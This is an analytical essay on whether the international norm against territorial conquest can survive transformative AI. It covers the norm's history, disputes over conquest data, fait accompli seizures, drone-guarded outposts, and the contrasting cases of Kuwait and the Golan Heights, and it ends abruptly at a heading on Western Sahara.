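# How Durable Is the Norm Against Territorial Conquest Under Transformative AI?

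## What the norm forbids and what is thought to hold it up

The territorial integrity norm, or norm against conquest, is the shared rule that no state may seize another state's territory by force. Almost every government endorses it, and each member of the United Nations accepts a version of it on joining. States still invade each other, but invading governments seldom claim a right to keep the territory they take. Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint the rule explains. Nuclear weapons, trade and American power all grew in the same decades, and any of them might have kept borders stable without the rule. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change several of these conditions at once, so the durability of the norm depends partly on which of them has kept borders stable.

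### How conquest became unlawful

For most of the modern era, a state that won land in war could expect to own it. Frederick II of Prussia defeated Austria in two battles, and the Treaty of Breslau gave Prussia rights over Silesia in 1742. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, describes declaring war, winning and signing a treaty as an accepted way of settling disputes. Goettlich recounts in *Could conquest return?* that the 17th-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that states should honour even unjust peace treaties, since wars might otherwise never end. As late as 1905, the jurist Lassa Oppenheim wrote that states and most legal writers recognised subjugation as a way of acquiring territory.

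Early opposition to conquest came from Latin America, where new republics feared reconquest by Europe and later pressure from the United States. At a conference of American states in 1889–90, the United States resisted a declaration against conquest that every other participant backed. After the First World War, members of the League of Nations made a broader promise in Article 10 of its Covenant to respect and preserve one another's territorial integrity. Nobody could settle what this required. France occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923, Italy took the Greek island of Corfu the same year, and an attempt within the League to define "aggression" failed.

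In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, most of the world's states, including the strongest, renounced war. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *The Internationalists* (2017), treat the Pact as the turning point between a world where might made right and the present one. In O'Mahoney's summary of their evidence, almost all the territorial transfers between 1929 and 1949 that other states refused to recognise were undone, and states that were attacked and then won mostly stopped at their old borders. However, much of this reversal was the work of Allied armies. The Soviet Union also gained land from Poland, Finland, Romania and Japan in the Second World War, and most governments went along with it. The Pact itself had no clause on territory. Its drafters had dropped language against annexation, a state's formal claim that territory it has taken is now its own.

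In January 1932, after Japanese troops had overrun much of Manchuria, US secretary of state Henry Stimson declared that the United States would not recognise the result. The Council of the League of Nations adopted the idea within weeks. Non-recognition, other states' refusal to accept that seizing territory gives legal title to it, has been part of international law ever since. It did not get Japan out of Manchuria or stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia.

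Article 2(4) of the UN Charter of 1945 went further. It bars members from threatening or using force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. But it did not settle whether a state that fought lawfully in self-defence could keep land it captured from the aggressor. The British lawyer Robert Jennings thought in 1946 that the Allies could have annexed Germany outright. As late as 1954, the UN's International Law Commission condemned only annexations carried out by unlawful means. Newly independent states pressed for a stricter rule and got it in 1970, when the General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration. It rules out acquiring territory by force, whether or not the force was lawful.

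The same states had also decided to keep the borders that empires left behind. Under the doctrine of *uti possidetis*, which Latin American governments pioneered, a new state keeps the administrative boundaries it had before independence. Most of Africa accepted this in the 1960s, and the successors of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia kept their former internal boundaries in the 1990s. Many of these borders divided peoples and made little sense locally. Kenya's delegate told the Security Council in 2022 that if African countries had insisted on ethnically uniform states instead, they would still be fighting over them.

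Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, found that about 80 percent of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with 30 percent (12 of 40 conflicts) between 1946 and 2000. Adjusted for the number of states, redistributions of territory were almost five times as frequent in the first half of the 20th century as in the second. Zacher warned that the criteria for including a conflict differ before and after 1945, so the comparison is rough.

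Zacher attributes the norm more to self-interest than to principle. Western governments wanted to prevent a third world war after territorial ambition had fed the first two, and they increasingly believed it was wrong to impose a government on people without their consent. Zacher doubted that either motive would have been enough alone. The Thirty Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars were also terrible, and no such norm followed them. Without the fear of war, liberal governments would probably have backed self-determination for every national group, which would have meant redrawing borders constantly. Poorer states supported the norm because ethnic groups straddled their frontiers, their armies were weak and, later, the economics of conquest changed. Because these pressures generally pushed in the same direction, Zacher thought it hard to say how much each one mattered. The long trend cannot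 settle that question, so cases in which only some of the pressures were present are more useful.

In *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) disputes the starting point of this history. Between 1815 and 1914, European empires conquered non-European peoples on a vast scale but took no territory from one another's established colonies. Goettlich argues that law explains much of this restraint. The old right of conquest gave a state authority over land it had already taken, but no general licence to take land. Governments also recognised a principle of territorial inviolability, which forbade hostile acts inside another state's borders.

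The evidence comes from two crises that stopped short of war. In 1885 Russian troops beat an Afghan force near Panjdeh. Britain had promised to defend Afghanistan, and it nearly went to war with Russia, but their joint boundary commission kept working, and Russia gave up another piece of land to keep Panjdeh. In 1898 a small French expedition and a larger Anglo-Egyptian force met at Fashoda on the upper Nile. Each government argued at length that it had not trespassed on the other's territory, and the French withdrew.

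Power explains Fashoda about as well as law does, since France was in no condition to fight Britain. Goettlich also grants that the record would probably not be spotless if colonial rivals had been at war with each other in Europe. Even so, the objection raises a different worry, that a norm can lose most of its value by coming to protect fewer states, without anybody repealing it. The colonial-era restraint on conquest worked, but it covered only the states that regarded each other as "civilised" and left everyone else open to attack.

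### What counts as conquest

A state attempts conquest when it uses military forces to seize another state's territory without consent and intends to keep it. Some attempts are faits accomplis, in which the attacker seizes a limited gain at once, hoping the victim will accept the loss rather than fight. Several other uses of force look similar but are not conquest attempts.

Elden (2005), in *Territorial integrity and the war on terror*, distinguishes two meanings of "territorial integrity". The first is that states should not take each other's land or promote secession there, and the second is that a state is sovereign inside its own borders. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 violated only the second, because the invaders overthrew the government but did not move the border. Goettlich calls this kind of regime change conquest without annexation and argues that a narrow focus on annexation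 helped the US government justify the war. The complaint has force, because people under foreign rule may care little about who holds formal title. But a rule about borders and a rule about intervention can fail separately, and only the first is the norm against conquest.

Occupation is military control without a claim to ownership. French troops held the Ruhr in 1923 to extract reparations, but the region remained German. In law an occupier is a temporary trustee, though occupation becomes harder to distinguish from ownership when it lasts for decades and the occupier starts to govern the land as its own.

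Secession creates a new state instead of enlarging an old one. In 1971 Indian troops intervened in Pakistan's civil war and secured the independence of Bangladesh, which India did not annex. The intervention would still be a violation under Elden's first meaning, which covers outside support for secession. Governments have also used secession to disguise conquest. Japan presented its puppet state in Manchuria as an act of local self-determination, and Russia held a referendum in Crimea in 2014 before annexing it.

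The hardest case is a state that uses force to recover its own recognised territory. Nagorno-Karabakh, a largely Armenian region, belonged to Azerbaijan when the Soviet Union broke up. Armenian forces took control of it in a war that ended in a ceasefire in 1994. Azerbaijan retook part of the lost land in 2020 and the rest in 2023, and nearly all the Armenian inhabitants fled. This was not conquest in the sense defined above, because the land was already legally Azerbaijan's. Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 2(4) allowed the use of force. Whether retaking land counts as conquest depends entirely on the date from which one counts ownership, usually the date of independence. India stretched the same argument much further in 1961, when it expelled Portugal from Goa and claimed that a colony seized centuries earlier had never stopped being Indian.

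### What might be holding the norm up

Nuclear weapons are the simplest candidate. A state with a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, can make conquering its homeland suicidal. It can extend the threat to protect its allies, though less believably. If this is what kept the major powers' borders in place, they would have stayed in place without any norm. But many pairs of neighbours have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear protector, so the ordinary cost of war has to deter them. Gat (2019), in *Is War Declining*, denies that this cost has risen, arguing that the wars of the past two centuries were no more expensive relative to wealth than earlier ones, and that war debts had already ruined Habsburg Spain and 18th-century France. If Gat is right, the cost of war alone cannot explain the decline of conquest, and the benefits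 of conquest must have changed.

Conquest may have declined because most of it stopped being profitable. An essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune attributes the decline in war to the industrial and commercial revolution, as Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill did in the 19th century. On this account, taking a province was a direct way to get richer when wealth came mostly from land and tribute, but an industrial country can buy what the province produces. Conquest also uses labour and capital that could have been productive in the civilian economy. This explanation applies only to governments that seek profit. Some want to restore lost honour or recover land they regard as historically theirs, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Revisionism reconsidered* points out, and they may accept a loss to do so.

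A conqueror also faces norm-driven penalties, meaning the sanctions, intervention, lost allies and opposition at home that arise because others think conquest is wrong. O'Mahoney gives the most detailed account of how they arise. A norm changes which reasons for an action other governments will accept, and a government that expects a hostile reception adjusts in advance. It may rename what it is doing, as Russia did with its "special military operation" in Ukraine, or do something different, such as seizing a small area without declaring war. Other governments adjust too, by refusing to recognise the results of a war they have condemned. Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises, cannot trade directly with the European Union half a century after the Turkish invasion. Interstate wars also end in peace treaties less often. More than 70 percent did before 1950, and about 15 percent have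 since.

O'Mahoney thinks war itself lost its legitimacy and the decline of conquest is one by-product. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, likewise infers from data on conquest attempts that the real constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war. The difference from Zacher's view matters for the future because, if other states object mainly to war, a conqueror may face a much milder response to a quick seizure with few deaths than to a bloody one.

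The penalties for conquest depend on whether other states and institutions are willing and able to impose them. Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, used two centuries of treaties to measure the norm and found that its strongest effects came through pressure from other states that had accepted it. Treaties that banned only violent territorial gains were associated with more conflict, perhaps because states sign them where they expect trouble. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, looks to sanctions and international courts as ways to punish Russia for invading Ukraine.

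The last thing thought to hold up the norm is the backing of the strongest state. The United States took the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam in 1898, and almost immediately began to publicly oppose conquest. Goettlich traces this to the "Open Door" policy in China, under which Washington demanded equal trading rights for all nations. American firms could expand abroad without annexation as long as no rival annexed the market and shut them out. After 1945 the United States also promised to defend dozens of allies, which protected their borders regardless of what anyone thought about the law. This support depends on one country's view of its own interests. It also strengthens the norm's other supports, since sanctions hurt most when the largest economy joins in.

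### What happens when power shifts

Two governments that both prefer peace can still go to war if one of them is about to become much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain fails because the rising government cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is strong enough to break it.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. They are equally strong today, each would lose 10 by fighting, and the winner would keep everything. War is therefore worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10), and both would do better to split the land evenly. Now suppose A will have a 90 percent chance of winning next year. War will then be worth 80 to A, so A will accept no less, and B can get at most 20. A can promise today to respect the even split, but next year it will gain by breaking its word. B therefore attacks now, because fighting is worth 40 and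 waiting is worth at most 20. With these numbers, B prefers war today if A's future chance of winning exceeds 70 percent, while a smaller shift leaves room for a deal.

Outside enforcement can make the bargain hold. If other states would punish A heavily enough for taking B's share, A's promise becomes believable and B has less reason to strike first. The norm against conquest can work this way as long as the enforcers are together strong enough to hurt A.

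Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically and militarily important work, and so changes growth and power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If one country (A) gets it well before the others, the states that would enforce the norm against it may be too weak to do so. In the extreme case, A would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all others and to keep that position. Smaller leads could still weaken some of the norm's supports. Machines that replace soldiers and administrators would make conquest cheaper, and a country that produces nearly everything it needs would lose less from sanctions. But fast growth at home could make foreign land hardly worth taking, and AI could help weaker states detect attacks and defend against them. A also has a strong motive to calm its neighbours before they act on their fears.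 It could try restraint, a policy of showing that it would not threaten other states' survival even if AI made this easy. It would then face the commitment problem again, because other states might not believe it.

The history of non-recognition shows how much a rule can depend on which states support it. In 1915 William Jennings Bryan, then US secretary of state, announced that the United States would not recognise agreements that impaired China's territorial integrity. Other governments largely ignored the note. Stimson sent a similar note in 1932, and it became international law. Goettlich gives two reasons for the difference. Japan's attacks had spread to Shanghai, where the colonial powers had people and property, and the First World War had turned the United States from a peripheral power into a central one while devastating its rivals.

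## The record of conquest attempts since 1945

Until recently, most scholars who counted conquests believed that conquest had declined sharply after 1945 and nearly ended after 1975. Zacher found that wars over territory moved borders far less often after 1945 than before. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal found that whole countries had almost stopped disappearing through conquest. Gary Goertz, Paul Diehl and Alexandru Balas, in *The Puzzle of Peace* (2016), also described a steep fall in violent transfers of land and attributed much of it to the norm.

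Altman challenged that finding in 2020 with a new data set of 151 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2018. Since 1945, only four attempts have aimed at a whole state, including Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, while about 65 have aimed at part of one. About half of all attempts in the data set succeeded, and the success rate was much the same before and after 1945.

Conquest became less common even on this count. If roughly 70 of the 151 attempts came after 1945, about 80 came in the 27 years before, so the rate fell from about three a year to one. However, many of the earlier attempts were part of the Second World War, and seizures of small places with few people and no garrison did not decline.

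### Why the counts disagree

Four decisions about what to count explain much of the gap between Altman and the earlier studies. One is whether to include failed attempts. Many studies rely on the Territorial Change data from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic catalogue of wars and disputes. These data omit failed attempts, which a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva calls their most important problem. But on Altman's own figures, this omission cannot explain much of the disputed trend. If about half of all attempts succeeded in both periods, leaving out the failures halves both counts, and the decline looks just as steep.

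Fazal counted the deaths of states, which is the right measure of whether countries still disappear. But it leaves out the border posts, islands and strips of desert that make up most of Altman's cases since 1945. Governments now mostly take small places, so a study that ignores them will find that conquest has nearly ended.

Researchers must also decide whether a conquest has to involve fighting. Zacher started from territorial wars, so he left out seizures that met no armed resistance. In late 1994 and early 1995, for example, China put up structures on Mischief Reef in the South China Sea, which the Philippines also claimed. The Philippines protested but did not fight. Such seizures are hard to find in the historical record, so Altman's count may still miss some, especially from earlier decades, when fewer people were watching.

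The last decision is whether to apply one standard to the whole period. Zacher acknowledged that he did not. When Altman recalculated the figures on a consistent basis, the share of territorial wars that ended with land changing hands fell from 80 percent to 59 percent, rather than to Zacher's 30 percent. These percentages depend heavily on which conflicts are counted. Zacher's 12 transfers are 30 percent of 40 conflicts but would be 60 percent of 20. A looser rule for the later period adds minor clashes that seldom move a border, which lowers the percentage even if wars themselves have not changed.

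The 21-point fall is still a decline, and nobody disputes that governments have largely stopped trying to absorb entire countries. The older finding holds for large conquests but not for small ones.

### How a fait accompli works

Before 1945, governments that wanted land often started a war and occupied as much as they could. Altman found that since then they have more often taken a small area and then tried to avoid a war. These faits accomplis increasingly target places with few people and no garrison, where the victim may not think the land is worth the lives needed to recover it.

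The risk of war depends heavily on the target. In Altman's data, war followed 78 percent of seizures of land with a major city, 36 percent where there were only smaller settlements, and 9 percent where nobody lived. War followed 46 percent of seizures where the victim had a garrison and 6 percent where it had none.

As a rough calculation, suppose the attacker keeps the land if the victim gives in, but gets no land and suffers the losses of a war if the victim fights. The attacker breaks even when the value of the land times the chance of peace equals the losses from war times the chance of war. At a 6 percent risk of war, the land has to be worth only about a sixteenth of those losses. At 46 percent it has to be worth about 85 percent of them, and at 78 percent about three and a half times as much. Trying to seize a city therefore makes sense only if the attacker values it very highly or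 has reason to think the victim will not fight.

The figures probably overstate a garrison's own effect. Governments station troops in places they already care about, and might fight for those places even without troops there. An attacker that takes on a garrison may also have already decided to accept a war. And overrunning a garrison usually means killing soldiers, so the two sides are already partway to war when the victim decides how to respond.

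Some of these gambles have failed and led to war. In April 1982 Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, where Britain kept a few dozen marines. The landing killed no British troops, but Britain sent a fleet, and about 900 people died before it recovered the islands in June. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers slipped into mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter near Kargil, in Kashmir. India fought for more than two months to get them back, and hundreds died on each side.

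A central argument of Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) is that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, even though the tactic is meant to avoid war. The danger is greater when the victim has powerful allies. Altman (2021) pointed out in *The Future of Conquest* that many of the most dangerous disputes are between China or Russia and American allies.

The book also extends the data through 2024, which raises the total by 24 to 175 attempts. At the earlier pace of about one attempt a year, the six additional years would have added only about six. Conquest attempts may have become several times more frequent after 2018, but it is more likely that Altman also found or reclassified some older cases, so the larger total is weak evidence of a recent surge.

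Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the economic or ethnic value of the land explains little about conquest attempts since 1945. On their account, people more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". Military officers take small pieces of disputed land in the hope of promotion or political office, especially in states where the armed forces have a lot of political power. *Taking Territory* adds national image and domestic politics as motives.

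Soyoung Lee's *Resources and Territorial Claims* (2024) used a century of Spanish colonial administrative records to identify land that states could plausibly have claimed on historical grounds. States were less likely to claim land that held oil or minerals, the opposite of what a theory of conquest for profit would predict. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* presents a mathematical model in which pressure from domestic opposition can push a government into a risky seizure of land of little value.

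The economic value of land is an unreliable guide to motive, though, because an economically worthless place can have military value. China later built a military airfield on Mischief Reef, which had been under water at high tide. Even so, if status and careers drive many seizures, greater wealth will not end them, because an officer seeking promotion doesn't need the territory to be profitable.

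### Whether the norm or the fear of war holds states back

Altman argues that fear of war is the real constraint on conquest because small seizures have persisted. If governments were obeying a rule against taking land, they should have cut back on every kind of conquest, but they gave up the kinds most likely to lead to war. Altman therefore treats the change in conquest as a result of the decline in war rather than a cause of it. Other states also rarely fight to enforce the norm. Third parties fired a shot on the victim's behalf in only five of 63 cases.

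The data are more convincing than the inference drawn from them. Other governments might object to all conquest but punish it in proportion to the damage, with heavy sanctions for seizing a province and a diplomatic protest for seizing a reef. Attackers would then stop seizing provinces but keep taking reefs, as they have done. The count of shots fired also leaves out most of the ways outsiders can punish a conqueror, such as sanctions, non-recognition and arming the victim.

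Governments that had already gone to war and won provide a better test. Vietnam overthrew Cambodia's government in 1979 and kept troops there for a decade. Tanzania drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda the same year, and the United States invaded Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003. None of the winners annexed the country it had defeated. Fear of starting a war can't explain this, since the war had already started. The norm could explain it, but so could the expense of governing an unwilling population, and these cases don't show how much of the restraint was due to the norm.

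The number of small seizures is also a poor measure of restraint. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, so there are far more borders to violate. If the number of seizures stayed level while the number of states more than tripled, the average state became less likely to lose land. The new states also brought new disputes, often over borders that colonial officials had drawn carelessly.

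A government usually claims land before seizing it, and the norm might work by discouraging the claim. Hensel and Frederick (2017), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, studied explicit claims by one government to land held by another from 1816 to 2001. Claims peaked around the First World War, and the average number per state has dropped sharply since then.

A later study used treaties to measure the norm, as Hensel had done in 2009. As treaties that require respect for borders in general became more common, governments made fewer new territorial claims. Claims also became less likely to end through conquest or a successful military threat. This result was statistically significant on three of the six measures of the norm and borderline on a fourth. But the norm had no consistent effect on whether the two sides used or threatened force during a claim.

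This last result fits Altman's picture better than it fits a simple story of growing respect for borders. The studies can both be right, because they count different things. If a government seizes a hill and holds it for decades while its neighbour still claims it, Altman would record a successful conquest, while Hensel and Frederick would record an ongoing claim. Hensel and Frederick also found that claims of all kinds were generally less likely to end when the norm was stronger, which suggests that the norm may freeze disputes without settling them.

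Results for territorial integrity treaties depend a good deal on the choice of measure. Treaties that banned only territorial gains made by force were associated with more new territorial claims. It is also hard to tell whether the treaties changed behaviour or merely recorded a change that had already happened. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, a 2009 study by Hensel, Allison and Khanani, found that such treaties usually came after a reduction in territorial conflict.

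As Duck of Minerva notes, the same study counted attempts to take land by force, including failures, and still linked the decline to the norm. Altman's objection to data that omit failures therefore does not refute the case for the norm as a whole, though it may weaken the argument in *The Internationalists* if Hathaway and Shapiro's evidence omits them.

The norm seems to restrain large conquests, where outsiders care enough to impose penalties, but it does much less to protect empty or lightly held land. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is therefore a more serious challenge to it than the seizure of another dozen reefs would be. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal describes the norm as "crumbling" but treats the invasion as an outlier because it aimed at an entire country. Fazal's main worry is that other powers may be more tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian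 land, particularly with international recognition.

The disagreement with Altman has the most practical importance for small seizures. If fear of bloodshed is the main restraint on them, a technology that let governments take or lose land without bloodshed would remove it.

### Machine surveillance and uncrewed outposts

Land grabs have often achieved surprise because nobody was watching the area. Shepherds alerted the Indian army to the intruders at Kargil months after the first of them had crossed, and the Philippines learned about the structures on Mischief Reef from fishermen. Today a government can watch such places with satellites, drones and fixed sensors, and software can compare thousands of images and flag the few that show changes. This matters most for long frontiers and scattered islands, where a state could never afford enough soldiers or analysts to watch the whole area.

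Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) call the hoped-for result "deterrence by detection". In the summary given in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), drones spot an enemy's preparations early enough for the defender to move its own forces, and the enemy sees this and decides not to attack. A defender might also publish the drones' pictures, which would make it harder for the attacker to deny what it was doing or to pretend that local people had done it.

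Early warning is only useful to a government that can act on it. Britain received intelligence on 31 March 1982 that Argentina was about to invade the Falklands, but its fleet was weeks away. In other cases the victim knows what has happened but decides that an uninhabited reef is not worth a war. Better sensors would have made little difference in those cases. They would most help a state like India in 1999, which had capable troops nearby but did not know it needed them.

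Sensors could also be easy to remove. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders who expect no retaliation for attacking a drone may be more willing to shoot one down. An attacker could therefore shoot down the defender's surveillance drones before moving in, with little risk of starting a war. The loss would warn the defender only if the defender didn't dismiss it as another accident or act of harassment.

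Machines could both watch land and guard it. A state that can't keep soldiers on every island might be able to guard many of them with cameras, jammers and remotely operated guns. On the face of it, more places would have a garrison, and an attacker could no longer take them unopposed.

A small garrison protects a place mainly by acting as a tripwire, a force that is too weak to stop an attack but whose loss would push its government into fighting. In 1999 the Philippines ran an old warship aground on Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef, and put marines aboard. The marines could not have beaten the Chinese navy, but China could not take the ship without confronting them. If the ship had held only cameras, China would have risked destroying only equipment.

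In the main experiment, Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan the American response to a crisis. In the scenario, a fictional US ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia, and Katunian forces shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Lin-Greenberg told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone and the other three that it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard had died. The two versions were otherwise identical, and Lin-Greenberg assigned participants to them at random.

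All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes on Katunia, but none of the four that had lost a drone did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one participant said, and some of the four teams joked about sending Katunia a bill. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the disputed area.

Several members of the drone teams still worried that Katunia would take advantage if the United States did nothing, and one team threatened to use force if there was another attack. Both groups talked more about preventing future attacks than about anger or revenge. A government might therefore tolerate the loss of one drone but respond strongly to a series of losses, or to a loss that was clearly part of a larger plan.

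Seven teams are too few for statistical conclusions, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers saved the pilot. This suggests that officers see an attack on a crewed aircraft as a different kind of act, whether or not anyone dies.

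Real incidents have followed a similar pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States answered with a cyberattack.

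A country that loses a reconnaissance drone still has all its territory, but one that loses an uncrewed outpost has also lost land. Voters may therefore care more about losing the outpost. The participants were also Americans with military backgrounds considering an ally's dispute, and a civilian leader whose own country had lost an island would face different pressures. For these reasons, these experiments probably understate how strongly a government would react to losing an outpost. They still give good reason to think it would react less strongly than if the attackers had killed its soldiers.

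By the break-even calculation, if attackers expected a machine garrison to bring the same risk of war as a human one, land would have to be worth about 85 percent of the cost of a war to tempt them. If they treated it as no garrison at all, the threshold would fall to about 6 percent. The true threshold is probably somewhere in between, but nobody has run an experiment that would show where.

Attackers can use machines too, which partly helps the defender. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025) describes how NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, but intercepted three crewed Russian jets that flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025 without trying to shoot them down. If a state seized an island using only robots, the victim could retake it more easily, because destroying the robots would kill no one. Two neighbours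 might then take and retake the same island several times without a war.

Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, describes a similar trade-off in the use of drones so far. Drones add "new rungs on the escalation ladder", giving governments more ways to use force short of war. Confrontations become more frequent because each one seems low-risk, but they do not necessarily escalate. The same pattern in territorial disputes would continue the trend that Altman found after 1945, towards smaller seizures and away from large wars. Small pieces of territory would become less secure, and deterring their seizure would depend more on the norm and less on the fear of bloodshed.

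Armed outposts that fire without a human order could upset this balance. If such an outpost killed soldiers trying to land, the attacker would have lost people while the defender had lost only equipment. In Lin-Greenberg's games, the side that lost crew members was the one that wanted to strike back. The risk of casualties might deter the attacker from landing, but if it didn't, the attacker would be the one under pressure to escalate.

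## Kuwait and the Golan Heights: one conquest reversed, one accepted

Other states seldom fight to undo a conquest, according to Altman's data. They did fight for Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in August 1990 and had lost by the end of February 1991. Israel took the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and still holds them, although the UN Security Council has declared Israel's claim void. The same rule against conquest applied in both cases, so the difference in outcome must be largely due to something other than the rule.

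### How a coalition reversed the annexation of Kuwait

Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and controlled the whole country within two days. The Security Council passed Resolution 660 on the first day, condemning the invasion and demanding an immediate and unconditional withdrawal. Fourteen of its 15 members voted in favour, and Yemen did not vote. On 6 August, the Council passed Resolution 661, imposing a trade embargo on Iraq and telling governments not to recognise any regime the occupiers set up. Iraq then announced a "comprehensive and eternal merger" with Kuwait, and the Council unanimously declared the annexation void in Resolution 662. Later that month it allowed warships to enforce the embargo.

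The embargo on Iraq was unusually tight. In December 1990 the CIA director, William Webster, told Congress that it had stopped more than 90 percent of Iraq's imports and 97 percent of its exports. Iraqi troops stayed in Kuwait anyway. On 29 November the UN Security Council had already adopted Resolution 678 by 12 votes to two, with one abstention. The resolution gave Iraq "one final opportunity" to comply with the Council's demands by 15 January 1991, after which states working with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to enforce them.

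About 40 countries joined the coalition, which had more than 950,000 troops, most of them American. It began bombing on 17 January, attacked on the ground on 24 February and stopped four days later, with Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, about half of them to accidents and other causes unrelated to enemy action. Estimates of Iraqi deaths are in the tens of thousands. Iraq formally recognised Kuwait's sovereignty in 1994.

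The norm contributed most clearly to the reversal because Iraq had annexed an entire member state of the United Nations. Nobody could mistake this for a border dispute, and every small state with a strong neighbour had a reason to object.

The other conditions had much less to do with the norm. Iraq and Kuwait together held about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and the Iraqi army was now on the border of Saudi Arabia, which held even more. The United States would have had a strong reason to resist Iraq even if conquest had been legal. The Soviet Union had armed Iraq for years and could have vetoed every resolution, but by 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West and economic help. Soviet consent would have been much less likely five years earlier, even though the rule against conquest was the same then.

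Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, though it was trying to build them. If it had succeeded, the coalition might have settled for defending Saudi Arabia rather than risk losing a city. Saudi Arabia let the coalition assemble on its territory, and a ground war would have been far harder without that access.

This probably understates the norm's contribution, because a strong legal case made the war easier to organise and pay for. Allied governments covered about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion it cost the United States. The US Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47, and UN approval may well have persuaded the three senators whose opposition would have defeated it. But Washington also used money to build support. It forgave about $7 billion of Egypt's debt, and cut aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against Resolution 678.

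In its previous war, Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and seized land in the oil-producing province of Khuzestan. The Security Council called for an end to the fighting but did not ask Iraq to withdraw until 1982, when Iranian forces had already retaken most of the land. The aggressor and the rule were the same as in 1990, and oil was at stake both times. But Iran's revolutionary government was holding American diplomats hostage and had few friends, and Iraq had not tried to abolish Iran as a state. Outsiders had little wish to help Iran, and the norm did not bring them to its defence.

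### The Golan Heights: void in law, held in practice

Ten days after invading Kuwait, Saddam Hussein proposed a settlement that would also require Israel to leave the Arab land it occupied. The United States refused to link the two disputes. Syria, which had lost the Golan Heights to Israel, sent troops to join the coalition against Iraq.

The Golan is a plateau overlooking northern Israel. When Israel captured it in June 1967, most of the Syrian inhabitants fled or had to leave. That November the Security Council adopted Resolution 242, which stressed that states may not acquire territory by war and called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in the conflict. The drafters left out "the" before "territories". In *Legitimate Conquests?* (2007), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, the legal scholar Eugene Kontorovich argued that they did so to permit a partial withdrawal while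 letting governments that wanted a full one vote for the text.

Israel held the Golan under military occupation for 14 years before its parliament extended Israeli law to the area on 14 December 1981. Most governments treated this as annexation, although the law did not use the word. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* lists it with Iraq's claim to Kuwait among the annexations of the 20th century.

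Three days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 497, which called the decision "null and void and without international legal effect" and demanded that Israel rescind it. If Israel refused, the Council would meet by 5 January 1982 to consider "appropriate measures". Israel refused, and the Council met. The United States had suspended a new strategic cooperation agreement with Israel in December, but on 20 January it vetoed a draft resolution that called for measures against Israel.

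Resolution 497 is legally similar to Resolution 662, but Iraq was already under an embargo when the Council declared its annexation of Kuwait void, and Israel never faced one over the Golan. Syria had lost a border region but still existed as a state, and no large oil supply was in danger. Israel was a close American ally, and most experts believed it had nuclear weapons. It could also present the original seizure as self-defence, since Syrian guns on the plateau had shelled Israeli villages before 1967. The 1970 declaration rules out keeping land even if it was taken in self-defence, but the argument made other governments less inclined to punish Israel.

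Non-recognition still left ownership of the Golan unsettled. Israel and Syria negotiated over it in the 1990s and came close to agreement in 2000, but they still disagreed over a strip of land beside the Sea of Galilee. Israel was probably motivated mainly by peace with Syria rather than doubts about its legal title, but it was treating land under Israeli law as something it could give back.

In March 2019 President Trump recognised the Golan as part of Israel. Britain, France and Germany said they would not do the same. Trump's decision changed little in the Golan itself, which Israel had controlled for half a century, but it ended the agreement among the Security Council's permanent members that the annexation was void.

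Israel took more Syrian land after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The government's collapse created the opportunity, and nobody can show that American recognition five years earlier made Israel more willing to use it. The old dispute continued after Assad's fall. In September 2025 the Syrian Foreign Ministry republished the text of Resolution 497 on its website.

### Western Sahara: acceptance by degrees

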